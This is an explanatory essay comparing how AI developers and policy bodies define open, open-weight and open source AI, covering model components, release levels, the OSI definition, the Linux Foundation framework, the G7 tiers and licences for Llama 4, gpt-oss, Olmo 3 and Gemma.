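# What "open" means in AI: open source, open weights and controlled access in company practice and government policy

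## What is released when an AI model is released?

An AI model is a program that has learned from many examples how to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers share their models with the public to very different degrees, and companies and governments use "open" for several of these arrangements. It can mean a file that anyone may download and run, a system whose makers document everything and license it freely, supervised use of a model that stays on its developer's computers, or a national strategy for spreading a country's technology. The choice of meaning has practical effects, because governments are weighing whether to require extra testing of open models before release or to exempt them from reporting duties, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that over 100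 experts helped to prepare.

Three AI releases from 2025 are all described as open, but people who download them receive quite different packages. Meta released Llama 4 in April, OpenAI released gpt-oss in August, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November.

### The parts of a model

The central part of any model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A language model computes its answer through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. A training program then feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (words and parts of words), compares the model's guess at each next token with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold whatever the model has learned. Anyone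 who has the weights can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence.

The architecture specifies the order in which a computer applies the weights, which are unusable without it. The larger of OpenAI's two models, gpt-oss-120b, has 36 layers, each with 128 alternative blocks called experts, of which it uses four for any one token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Deployment code, which engineers usually call inference code, loads the weights, turns the user's text into tokens, runs the calculations the architecture specifies and turns the model's tokens back into text. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on conversations in a particular format, and warns that the models need software that follows it to perform at their best, for instance by deleting the model's earlier reasoning before the next turn.

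Weights, architecture and inference code are enough to run a model. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested whether models can spot errors in restructured software. The researchers ran the smaller gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-20b, on a Mac Mini desktop computer. To use GPT-5.4, they needed a key from OpenAI and had to send every request to its servers.

Training code and training data let people investigate why a model behaves as it does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how research suffers when the data is missing. Many researchers study reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers, by applying it to other developers' open-weight models. If the original training data contained the test questions, the model can improve by recalling the answers, and meaningless rewards then seem to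 work as well as accurate ones. Researchers who have only the weights can't easily rule this out.

Documentation comes in a few standard forms. A model card sets out intended uses and test results, a data card summarises the training data, and a technical report describes how the developer made the model. Readers can learn what the developer claims from these documents, but cannot check the claims from them alone. The licence sets out whether others may use, change and pass on the other components. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components in all. It notes that developers often release weights under software licences such as Apache 2.0, which are meant for code, although weights are data. It calls the result an untested legal grey area.

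### Why "source" fits a model badly

In ordinary software, it is fairly clear what the source is. A programmer writes source code, a compiler turns it into the file that runs, and anyone who wants to change the software edits the code, because the compiled file is nearly unreadable. Nobody writes a model's weights the way a programmer writes code, but people who want to change a model work on its weights.

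People can adapt a model whose weights have been released by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training for a while on a smaller set of new examples. This changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts, or a university might use texts in a language that the original developer neglected. Neither needs the original training data. Fine-tuning is cheap but somewhat imprecise. Hostile users can weaken a model's safety training deliberately, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites evidence that well-meaning users can do so by accident, through changes that look harmless and that standard tests often miss.

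Nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data. Weights therefore resemble source code for someone who wants to modify a model, but a compiled file for someone who wants to reproduce it or trace a fault to its cause. This limit remains even when later work on a model is completely public. DR Tulu, an AI search agent, was released with its weights, training data and code, but according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026) its developers had started from another developer's open-weight model, whose original training data is not fully available. Outsiders can repeat the training that DR Tulu's developers added, but not the training of the original model.

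*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute over whether training data is part of a model's "source". Some people argue that data does the job of source code because the weights encode its statistical patterns. Others answer that privacy, copyright licences and consent often prevent developers from publishing it. This is a reasonable point about what developers can lawfully do, but it doesn't refute the first claim, because outsiders can't rebuild a model without its data, however good the reason for withholding it. Formal definitions of open source AI, meaning AI that anyone is free to use, study, modify and share, differ mainly in how much data they require.

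Even a fully published model is hard to rebuild. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips to train and evaluate the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, and they put the cost at $2.75 million. Ai2 also publishes small samples of its data for researchers with less money.

### From internal use to full release

A developer has many options between keeping a model to itself and publishing everything. Bengio and colleagues arrange them in seven levels, in a table adapted from 2024 work by Rishi Bommasani. The levels below and the first six examples are theirs. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) had already placed releases on a gradient from fully closed to fully open. An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another.

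| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application, such as a chatbot | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access to the model | Send it requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt it as well, while the weights stay with the developer | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
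| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Study and rerun the training too, within the limits of the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | OLMo (Ai2) |

The first four levels describe closed models. The developer keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through its service. The difference between the fourth and fifth levels matters most for control. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API never holds the changed model, and the provider can monitor use, limit requests or close an account.

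A single ladder leaves out some differences between releases. Solaiman treats the screening of users as a separate choice, since a developer can offer a chatbot, an API or a download to everyone or only to selected people. (Controlled access means use on terms that a gatekeeper sets and enforces.) She also includes staged release, such as OpenAI's publication of its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, while it and its partners studied possible misuse. GPT-2 is now simply a downloadable model, so a release's place on the ladder can depend on the date.

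The ladder handles licences worst. The table separates restricted from unrestricted use only for releases that include data and code, so gpt-oss, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, is on the same level as Llama 4, under a restrictive licence that Meta wrote itself. White and colleagues avoid this by using "completeness" for how many components a developer publishes and "openness" for what the licences allow. By these definitions, BLOOM, a multilingual model that an international research community built in public, is fairly complete but not open, while gpt-oss has a permissive licence but is far from complete. I think this distinction is more useful than the ladder for arguments about law, and the ladder is more useful for arguments about who can physically do what with a model.

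### Parameters and training compute

Two numbers describe the size of a model, and several government rules use one or the other as a threshold. One is the parameter count, which is for practical purposes the number of weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file, which fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. The file is that small because OpenAI stores most of the weights at about four bits each. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, the model would take up about 234 GB, so the parameter count alone does not determine what hardware a user needs.

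Training compute is the number of calculations that went into setting the weights, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications of a computer). Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of Meta's two released models, took 5.0 million hours of H100 time, according to the copy of Meta's model card in NVIDIA's *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct*. One chip working alone would have needed about 570 years. A common rule of thumb turns this kind of training into FLOP:

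training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's active parameters are the weights it uses for a given token. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per active parameter to run the model forward and four more to calculate how to correct the weights. Scout has 17 billion active parameters and was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

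A rule that counts parameters can rank two models differently from a rule that counts FLOP. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion, but training Maverick took only 2.38 million chip-hours, less than half as many as Scout. Both models use 17 billion parameters per token, but Maverick needed fewer FLOP because it was trained on fewer tokens, about 22 trillion, according to the model card in Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*.

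### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer who offers a model through an API can change or withdraw it for everyone. The developer loses that control by publishing the weights, because each download is a complete copy that works without the original. The gpt-oss-20b file is 12.8 GiB, about the size of a few films, and anyone can share it.

Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies of a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders casual malicious users. But deletion doesn't affect copies that people have stored at home or uploaded elsewhere. Similarly, a developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to bypass its refusals, and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access. It therefore tried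 the attack itself before the release, by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b for dangerous biological and cyber tasks. It concluded that the result stayed below its own threshold for "High" capability, and it did not publish the altered versions.

Weights can also become public before their developer intends. According to Solaiman, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later. A permanent copy of a model's weights is also useful for research. A scientist who keeps a copy of gpt-oss-20b can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, while the provider of a hosted model may have changed or retired it.

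### What Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 4 contain

| Component | Olmo 3 (Ai2) | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Llama 4 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Final models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and all intermediate versions | Final models of 20.9 and 116.8 billion parameters | Scout and Maverick, on acceptance of Meta's licence |
| Architecture | Public | Public | Public |
| Inference code | Public | Public | Public |
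| Training code | Public, including the code that prepared the data | Not released | Not released |
| Training data | Public | Described in outline | Described by type of source |
| Documentation | Technical report, training logs, evaluation code | Model card with safety tests | Model card, no research paper |

Ai2 released Olmo 3 with what it calls the "model flow", meaning every stage, dataset and intermediate version that went into the model. Its announcement, *Olmo 3*, uses "fully open" for models whose training data, code and weights are all public. Ettinger and colleagues publish the exact mixture of text the model was trained on and the larger pool they drew it from, which contains 9 trillion tokens for the first stage of training. Users can trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to the documents behind it.

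OpenAI describes its training data in a few lines, as a text-only collection of trillions of tokens with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge. It says it filtered out harmful material, especially on biological weapons, but outsiders can test how well the filter worked only by questioning the finished model. OpenAI did release the weights under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and reference code for running the models with tools such as a web browser.

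Llama 4 comes with more conditions. According to the OSAI Index, an online catalogue that checks models component by component, users who want the weights must sign Meta's licence and provide a large amount of personal information, and the public code only runs the model. Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training when Scout and Maverick were released and which *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists only as a preview. Meta says its training data includes publicly available and licensed material as well as information from its own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with its assistant. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* credits the company with disclosing these collection methods, but a list of sources does not let anyone search the data itself.

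A model's size does not determine how much its developer releases. Olmo 3, which is fully published, stops at 32 billion parameters, but in September 2026 IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released six models with their weights, training data, code and intermediate versions. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* gives the largest as 375 billion parameters, close to Maverick's 400 billion.

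## When does a model count as open source?

"Open source" is a narrower term than "open". Whether it applies to Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 4 depends on a definition that programmers wrote for ordinary software in 1998, and on how they and several governments have since adapted it to AI.

### The 1998 definition and the four freedoms

Programmers coined "open source" in 1998, partly because newcomers thought the older term "free software" meant software that cost nothing, according to *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, a 2026 essay by the software analyst firm RedMonk. The campaigners behind "free software" still use the term, and by "free" they mean liberty. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. Sellers may charge for copies, but nobody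 may forbid commercial use.

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the definition of open source software and a list of licences that meet it. In *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), it gives ten criteria and the reasons for each. The criteria come from guidelines that the volunteers behind Debian, a free operating system, wrote for their own use. They require, for instance, that a licence let anyone redistribute the software and build on it, and that it not exclude any person, group or field of work. A licence that bars businesses or genetic researchers does not meet the definition, however good the motive.

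Another criterion requires developers to supply source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", so a company can't meet the definition by publishing deliberately scrambled code. The Free Software Foundation defines source code in almost the same words.

The licence criteria are fairly easy to apply to AI, because anyone can read a licence and see whether it forbids something. The source code criterion is harder to apply, because people usually adapt a model by working on its weights but build one by working on code and data.

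### The Open Source AI Definition, requirement by requirement

According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, when the Initiative started work on AI, nobody had a clear answer about the preferred form for modifying an AI system. The Initiative put this question to groups of volunteers, who examined existing systems. It published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024 (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, 2025).

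The Open Source Initiative's definition begins with the four freedoms, adapted to AI. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the initiative requires developers to release three things.

Developers must provide "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The description must be complete, covering even data they cannot share, and must explain where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list all training data that is publicly available or that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

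Developers must publish the complete code for preparing the data, training the system and running it, under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative. The Initiative's 1998 definition of open source software never required anyone to publish a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program. The Initiative says it treats training code differently because compilers are standardised and training code is not, so nobody could rebuild a model with substitute code.

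**Parameters.** The Open Source Initiative requires developers to release the weights under "OSI-approved terms". It avoided the word "licence" because no court has settled whether copyright covers weights. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, points out that a licence presupposes a right over the thing licensed, and that weights fit no established legal category. It suggests that the right protecting investment in databases might apply, but this right exists only in Europe.

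The definition sets the same requirements for a whole system, a single model or the weights alone. OpenAI released gpt-oss's weights under Apache 2.0, an approved licence, but they don't count as "open source weights" under the definition because OpenAI has published neither the model's training code nor a full account of its training data.

In its FAQ, the Initiative sorts training data into four classes. Open data is data that anyone may copy, change and share again. Public data is data that people can inspect for as long as it stays online. Obtainable data comes from third parties, sometimes for a fee. For unshareable data, such as personal records, the Initiative expects a description detailed enough that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

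The Open Source Initiative's answers to questions about its definition do not quite match the definition itself. In the answers, the Initiative writes that developers must share open data, and it includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form for making modifications. The definition does not require developers to share this data. A developer that created its own training examples and could lawfully publish them seems to satisfy the definition by describing them instead of publishing them.

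It is also hard to say how much detail is enough. While testing the definition, volunteers passed Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project, and failed Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral. The Open Source Initiative gave two answers on Falcon, a model from an institute in Abu Dhabi. During the drafting, its *Explaining the concept of Data information* listed Falcon among the models that would fail even under a better licence, because its developers did not share data information. The Initiative's later answers list it among those that would probably pass with a different licence. The Initiative says that none of these results are certifications and that it will not rule on individual systems in future, so developers decide for themselves whether they comply, and others can dispute their claims.

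### The dispute over training data

The Free Software Foundation applies a stricter test, calling a machine learning application free only if users have the four freedoms for all its training data, as FOSS Force reports. In slides on the foundation's criteria for a 2025 developers' conference, Kooyman adds that users should be able to retrain a system from scratch as well as continue its training. An April 2026 post by the foundation still listed complete training inputs among the things users need, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. Members of Debian, whose guidelines were the model for the 1998 definition, drafted a proposal in 2025 that would exclude some systems the Initiative might accept. ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* quotes a critic named Zaitsev, who objects that a system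 without data freely available to everyone is not the same as open source.

The critics argue that the point of source code is to let users do whatever the original programmers could do. A model's developers can remove documents from its training data, change the balance of languages or filter more strictly, and then train again. Users who have only a description of the data can't do this or check the developers' account of it. They therefore depend on the developers in a way that Linux users don't depend on Linux's programmers.

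The Initiative disputes the comparison with source code. Humans write the code of Linux, and anyone can read it and rebuild exactly the same program from it. A model instead acquires its abilities in training, which even its developers struggle to repeat reliably. The Initiative also reports that its volunteers thought the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a system than the data did.

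In a thread on the Initiative's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a defender of the draft argued that nobody rebuilds OLMo or Pythia from scratch just to check the build, because retraining is expensive and produces a slightly different model, and that people fine-tune existing models instead. Another participant strongly disagreed.

The difficulty of reproducing a model exactly is a weaker argument against requiring its training data than the Initiative suggests. Critics can accept a similar model, and the Initiative itself promises users only a "substantially equivalent" one. Some important uses of the data also don't involve retraining. If a model repeats a false claim about a drug, someone with the data can search it for the claim and see how often it occurs and in which documents. Someone with only a description of the data can fine-tune the model to answer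 differently, but can't find out where the error came from. Researchers who want to know whether a model saw the test questions in training have the same problem. The Initiative concedes in its answers that open data is the best way to let users study a system. This matters because studying a system is one of the four freedoms, even if the data is not part of the preferred form for modifying it.

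The argument that nobody retrains models is stronger, but it is about cost. Ai2's $2.75 million for one version of Olmo 3 is more than most users can afford, and fine-tuning covers most of what they want. But the freedoms of free software do not depend on how many people exercise them. Few users recompile an operating system, but the rest benefit from those who can. Universities, governments and companies can afford to train models of moderate size, and some do.

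Defenders also point to the law, and here they are on firmer ground. European copyright exceptions allow developers to train on protected works but not to redistribute them, as All Things Open notes. Privacy law protects medical records, and people in different countries disagree about which works are in the public domain. The Initiative gives three awkward cases:

- The Pile, the dataset behind Pythia, went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, although sharing it appears to be legal in Japan. If open source AI required the data, Pythia might count as open source in one country only, or stop being open source on the day its dataset disappeared.
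- Ai2 first released Dolma, the dataset behind its early OLMo models, under a restrictive licence and later switched to a permissive one. The Initiative thinks that Dolma has the same legal uncertainties as the Pile, though nobody had sued Ai2 when it wrote.
- In federated learning, a model learns from data that stays on many separate devices, so there is never a single dataset to publish.

The Initiative adds that developers who publish their data are easier to sue than closed developers who may have used the same material. It says open source AI would be confined to a tiny niche if it could use only open data.

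These are good reasons for developers not to publish, but they don't show that users have the same freedoms without the data. A hospital that rebuilds a dataset from its own patients' records gets a comparable model but still can't inspect the original data. The Initiative's better argument is that the GNU project, the Free Software Foundation's own programming effort, has long allowed free programs to rely on some system libraries that are not free, because this produced more free software. On this view, data information is a similar compromise, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it gives up too much.

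What happened to the Pile is also some evidence against relying on data information. A list of where to find public data goes out of date when the data goes offline, and the Initiative admits that this happens. Users then have to find a substitute, and they can't tell how close it is to the original.

The defenders' weakest point is the size of the datasets. RedMonk considers it a legitimate concern that very large datasets are impractical to release, but Ai2 publishes the pool of 9 trillion tokens from which it drew Olmo 3's first-stage training data. At about four bytes per token, the pool takes up some 36 terabytes and fits on a few large hard drives, so it is inexpensive to store and share, even though training on it is expensive.

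None of these arguments justifies withholding data that a developer could lawfully and easily publish, yet the definition seems to permit it. A narrower exception would address most of the critics' complaint and still let medical models qualify. The G7 ministers adopted a rule with such an exception in 2026.

### The Model Openness Framework

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many large open source projects, published its Model Openness Framework in March 2024. The framework, by White and colleagues, divides the 17 components of a release into three classes, each including everything in the class below it.

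| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card and data card; sample outputs are optional |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and testing the model, the test data, and supporting software |
| I, Open Science | Also a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and intermediate versions of the weights; other metadata is optional |

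The framework grades completeness, but its licence rule is pass or fail. Each component needs a suitable open licence to count, and a release gets no class if any Class III component lacks one. White and colleagues name the Llama 2 licence among those that don't qualify because they restrict use. They also cite a count in which 64.67% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence, so people can download these models but have no clear permission to do anything with them.

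Training data is the exception to the licence rule. Developers must supply it for Class I, but under any licence or none, and they may link to raw data elsewhere if they publish the code that processed it. Class I is therefore stricter than the Initiative's definition in requiring the data, but looser about what people may do with it. A system that meets the Initiative's definition but withholds its data can't reach Class I, although the definition does require some Class I material, such as the code that prepared the data. The two still overlap considerably. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, notes that the definition the Initiative was then proposing used 11 of the framework's components.

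Developers classify their own models by listing each model's components and licences in an online form, the Model Openness Tool, which works out the class and provides a badge for the project's web page. Other people can file disputes, but the only penalty for a false claim is a damaged reputation.

inno3 sees the framework as an industry compromise that lets large companies say they are open while they keep their data and training code secret. This is partly fair. A company can earn a badge that reads "Open Model" without publishing either. But inno3 gives Llama as an example, and White and colleagues' licence rule excludes Llama. Class III also requires more than the weights and architecture that inno3 mentions, because the developer has to document the model and its data as well. The criticism fits a permissively licensed and well-documented model much better.

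### The G7 ministers' four tiers

G7 digital and technology ministers approved the non-binding *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* in Paris on 29 May 2026 (G7, 2026). According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), its staff helped draft the text over three months and took part in the negotiations. The ministers describe openness as a spectrum, consider five elements (weights, deployment code, training code, training data and restrictions on use) and define four tiers.

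| Tier | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | All of it, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for instance by purpose, country or commercial use |

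In the G7 ministers' Open Source AI tier, developers may withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, and they must then provide data information in its place. RedMonk takes the ministers' earlier phrase "possibly full training data" to mean that developers may choose whether to include the data. The Initiative, which helped to write the text, reads it the stricter way and notes that the exceptions are narrower than in its own definition. A developer who prefers to keep lawful, shareable data private can therefore meet the Initiative's definition as written, but not the G7's.

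The ministers also require less in another respect, because the G7 wants data information only for the missing data, while the Initiative wants it for all the data. It is unclear what "legally impossible" covers. Much web text is in the position the Initiative describes, where sharing is not clearly illegal but nobody can guarantee that it is legal. A cautious company would call sharing it legally impossible, but Ai2 has published such data. The ministers do not name anyone to decide. Their glossary also contains an editing slip, "must should include", which leaves open whether its list of contents for data information is compulsory.

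All four tiers cover only AI that developers release free of charge, whereas the older tradition lets a programmer sell copies as long as the buyers receive the freedoms. The difference has little effect now because developers who publish weights almost always do so for free.

The third tier, Open Weights AI, causes more confusion. In common usage, an open-weight model is any model whose weights people can download. Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*, a newsletter article written while the Initiative was still drafting its definition, names Llama as the most popular example of what people call open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists Llama 4 as open-weight. But the G7's Open Weights AI requires an open source licence, one that lets people use, inspect, modify and redistribute the model without restrictions. Llama 4's licence has restrictions,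 so the G7's terms make it Weights Available AI. Officials who agree on a policy for "open-weight models" could therefore disagree about whether it covers Meta's model.

The tiers also hide some differences between models. BLOOM falls into the lowest tier because its licence prohibits certain harmful uses, but that tier also includes models released without any training code or data. The Model Openness Framework gives BLOOM no class for the same reason.

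Tens of thousands of models on Hugging Face use licences of this kind, known as responsible AI licences, according to inno3. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* criticises the Initiative for ignoring how common they are, and suggests that sharing with a few restrictions can be a meaningful form of openness. The Free Software Foundation calls the licences unethical. The Initiative, the Linux Foundation and the G7 ministers disagree about data, but all three say a model is not open source if its licence bans any uses, even plainly harmful ones.

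Some supporters of open source dislike tiers altogether. A participant in the forum thread warned that formal degrees of openness would help companies that exaggerate how open they are, and said the Initiative had resisted such schemes for 26 years. This is a real risk if companies quote only the flattering part of a label. The ministers respond by asking anyone who calls an AI open to state which components are available and with what restrictions. They also keep a yes-or-no test for the term "open source", so the tiers leave companies less room to exaggerate than the critic feared.

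### Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 4 under the three schemes

No official body has the job of rating individual models, so the table below applies the published criteria to what each developer has released. The European Union's AI Act has a separate legal test for open source models, with different consequences.

| Scheme | Olmo 3 (Ai2) | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Llama 4 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Meets it | Fails: no training code, and only an outline of the data | Fails: restrictive licence, no training code, and only the types of data source |
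| Model Openness Framework | Class I | Class III at most | No class: restrictive licence |
| G7 Vision | Open Source AI with Open Data | Open Weights AI | Weights Available AI |

Olmo 3's results assume that Ai2 uses suitable licences throughout, as the Initiative's volunteers found for an earlier OLMo. Its place in the G7's top tier is the least certain result, because that tier also requires an open source licence for the training data. Ai2 can license its own selection and processing of web text, but it doesn't own the copyright in every page. On a strict reading, no model trained on a large crawl of the web could reach the top tier, and Olmo 3 would drop to the Open Source AI tier.

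It is unclear whether gpt-oss qualifies for any class under the Model Openness Framework. Its Apache 2.0 licence is acceptable for the weights, although White and colleagues would prefer a licence designed for data. But Class III also requires a data card with summary statistics and key information about the dataset, and OpenAI gives only a few lines. A lenient reader might accept them, but a strict one would give gpt-oss no class. Its G7 tier is clearer, provided that OpenAI's separate usage policy adds no restrictions to the licence.

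Llama 4's licence alone makes it fail all three tests for open source, so it would still fail if Meta published all its training data and code. OpenAI's licence is already good enough, but the company would have to publish more components.

### RedMonk's count

RedMonk sorted a sample of 68 models into the G7's tiers shortly after the ministers published them. It classed 28 as closed, 20 as Open Weights AI and 20 as Weights Available AI. None qualified for either of the open source tiers.

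Some developers disclose part of how they train their models. IBM publishes detailed documentation of its training but not the code. Meta has released scripts for fine-tuning Llama. In RedMonk's view, the Chinese developer DeepSeek went furthest, publishing code for reinforcement learning and for distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers), but not for the whole training process.

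RedMonk concludes that the G7 has in effect replaced "open source AI" with "open weights" as the practical term, since no major competitive model meets the stricter definition of open source. RedMonk welcomes the change because companies could then advertise open weights without diluting the meaning of "open source" in software.

RedMonk's count of zero depends on which models it sampled. It left out OLMo and Pythia, which it acknowledges provide data, code and weights, because it considered them not particularly competitive. The count therefore covers only models that RedMonk thinks businesses would choose, and doesn't rule out open source AI outside the sample. RedMonk calls the sample representative, but its essay names only a few of the models, and a different choice could change the even split between the two lower tiers. Each model also counts once, however many people use it.

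RedMonk's sample is also a few months old, and it predates the 375-billion-parameter model that the institute in Abu Dhabi released with its data and training code in September 2026. If that model's licences meet the G7's terms and its performance meets RedMonk's standard, the next count will have at least one model in the open source tiers.

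## What do companies mean when they call a model open?

Companies usually call a model open when outsiders can download its weights, but the terms of the download differ greatly. In 2023, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the company's Llama 2 model as open source, although a clause in its licence barred Meta's rivals from using it (Fortune, 2023). Meta released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) also calls it open source, and the model's licence has no such clause.

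### What the licences forbid

Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 4, which people accept by clicking a button or by using the model. According to the text in Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, they may use, change and pass on the model for free, including in commercial products. But a company needs separate permission, which Meta may refuse for any reason, if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. The clause therefore applies only to the few companies that were already that large in March 2025, and a start-up that reaches 700 million users later keeps its rights.

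The licence also requires anyone who distributes Llama 4, or a product containing it, to display the words "Built with Llama". If they use the model or its output to train another model and distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama". Licensees who sue anyone, claiming that Llama 4 or its output infringes their rights, lose their licence on the day they file.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans crimes such as fraud and writing malware, but also some uses that are legal in most countries. It forbids using the model for warfare, espionage or the nuclear industry, or to operate critical infrastructure, transport or heavy machinery. For example, a railway that used Llama 4 to run its trains would break the terms even if its regulator approved.

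The same policy withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. Scout and Maverick both handle images, so the exclusion covers every Llama 4 model that Meta released. People in the EU may still use finished products that contain these models. The Decoder reported that Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act.

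Google has two sets of terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, last changed on 1 April 2026, still apply to versions before Gemma 4. They set no limit on the number of users and exclude no regions, but Google bans the uses listed in its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. Google reserves the right to update that list, so it could later forbid a product that a business has already built on an older Gemma model. Anyone who passes on the model, or a different model trained on Gemma's answers to perform like it, must write the same bans into their agreement with the next user.

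Google dropped all of these terms for Gemma 4, which it released on 2 April 2026 under Apache 2.0, the standard software licence that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. Apache 2.0 permits any use. People who redistribute the model must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the shorter MIT licence, which requires only that people keep the copyright notice and licence text.

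| | Llama 4 | Gemma before Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer) | MIT (DeepSeek R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may not use it | Companies above the user ceiling; people and companies in the EU | Nobody by size or place | Nobody | Nobody |
| Forbidden uses | A long list, including some legal uses | A list that Google may change | None | None |
| Other models trained on its answers | Allowed, but the name must begin with "Llama" | Google's terms apply to models built to perform like Gemma | No condition | No condition |
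| How rights end | Breach, or an infringement suit over the model | Breach | Patent rights end for anyone who brings a patent suit over the model | No such clause |

Some developers restrict only uses that compete with their own business. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 under a licence that allows people to run and fine-tune it. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, companies with high revenue from selling access to the model need a separate agreement. Moonshot also sells access, so the clause protects its income without affecting most other users.

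A licence cannot physically stop anyone from misusing a model. Google's older terms reserve a right to restrict misuse of Gemma "remotely or otherwise", but the company cannot reach a copy on somebody's own computer. Licences mainly influence organisations with lawyers and a reputation to protect. The ban on running critical infrastructure is therefore likely to deter a careful power company, but a fraudster will ignore the ban on fraud. A use policy is a weak safety measure, and Meta loses little by dropping it.

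### Why companies give weights away

Open-weight models bring in little money directly. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites data from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, showing that open models account for 20% of tokens used but 4% of revenue. If closed models make up the rest, they earn about six times as much per token. A company that releases weights usually expects to benefit in some other way.

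One benefit is adoption, because developers who learn to use a model tend to build tools for it, which makes it more attractive to other developers. In April, Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) reported over 400 million downloads of Gemma models and more than 100,000 variants, and in August, Farabet and Lacombe's *Inside the Gemmaverse* (2026) announced the billionth download. Though good publicity, these figures are a poor measure of how many people use the models, because one person can download a model many times and automated systems do so constantly.

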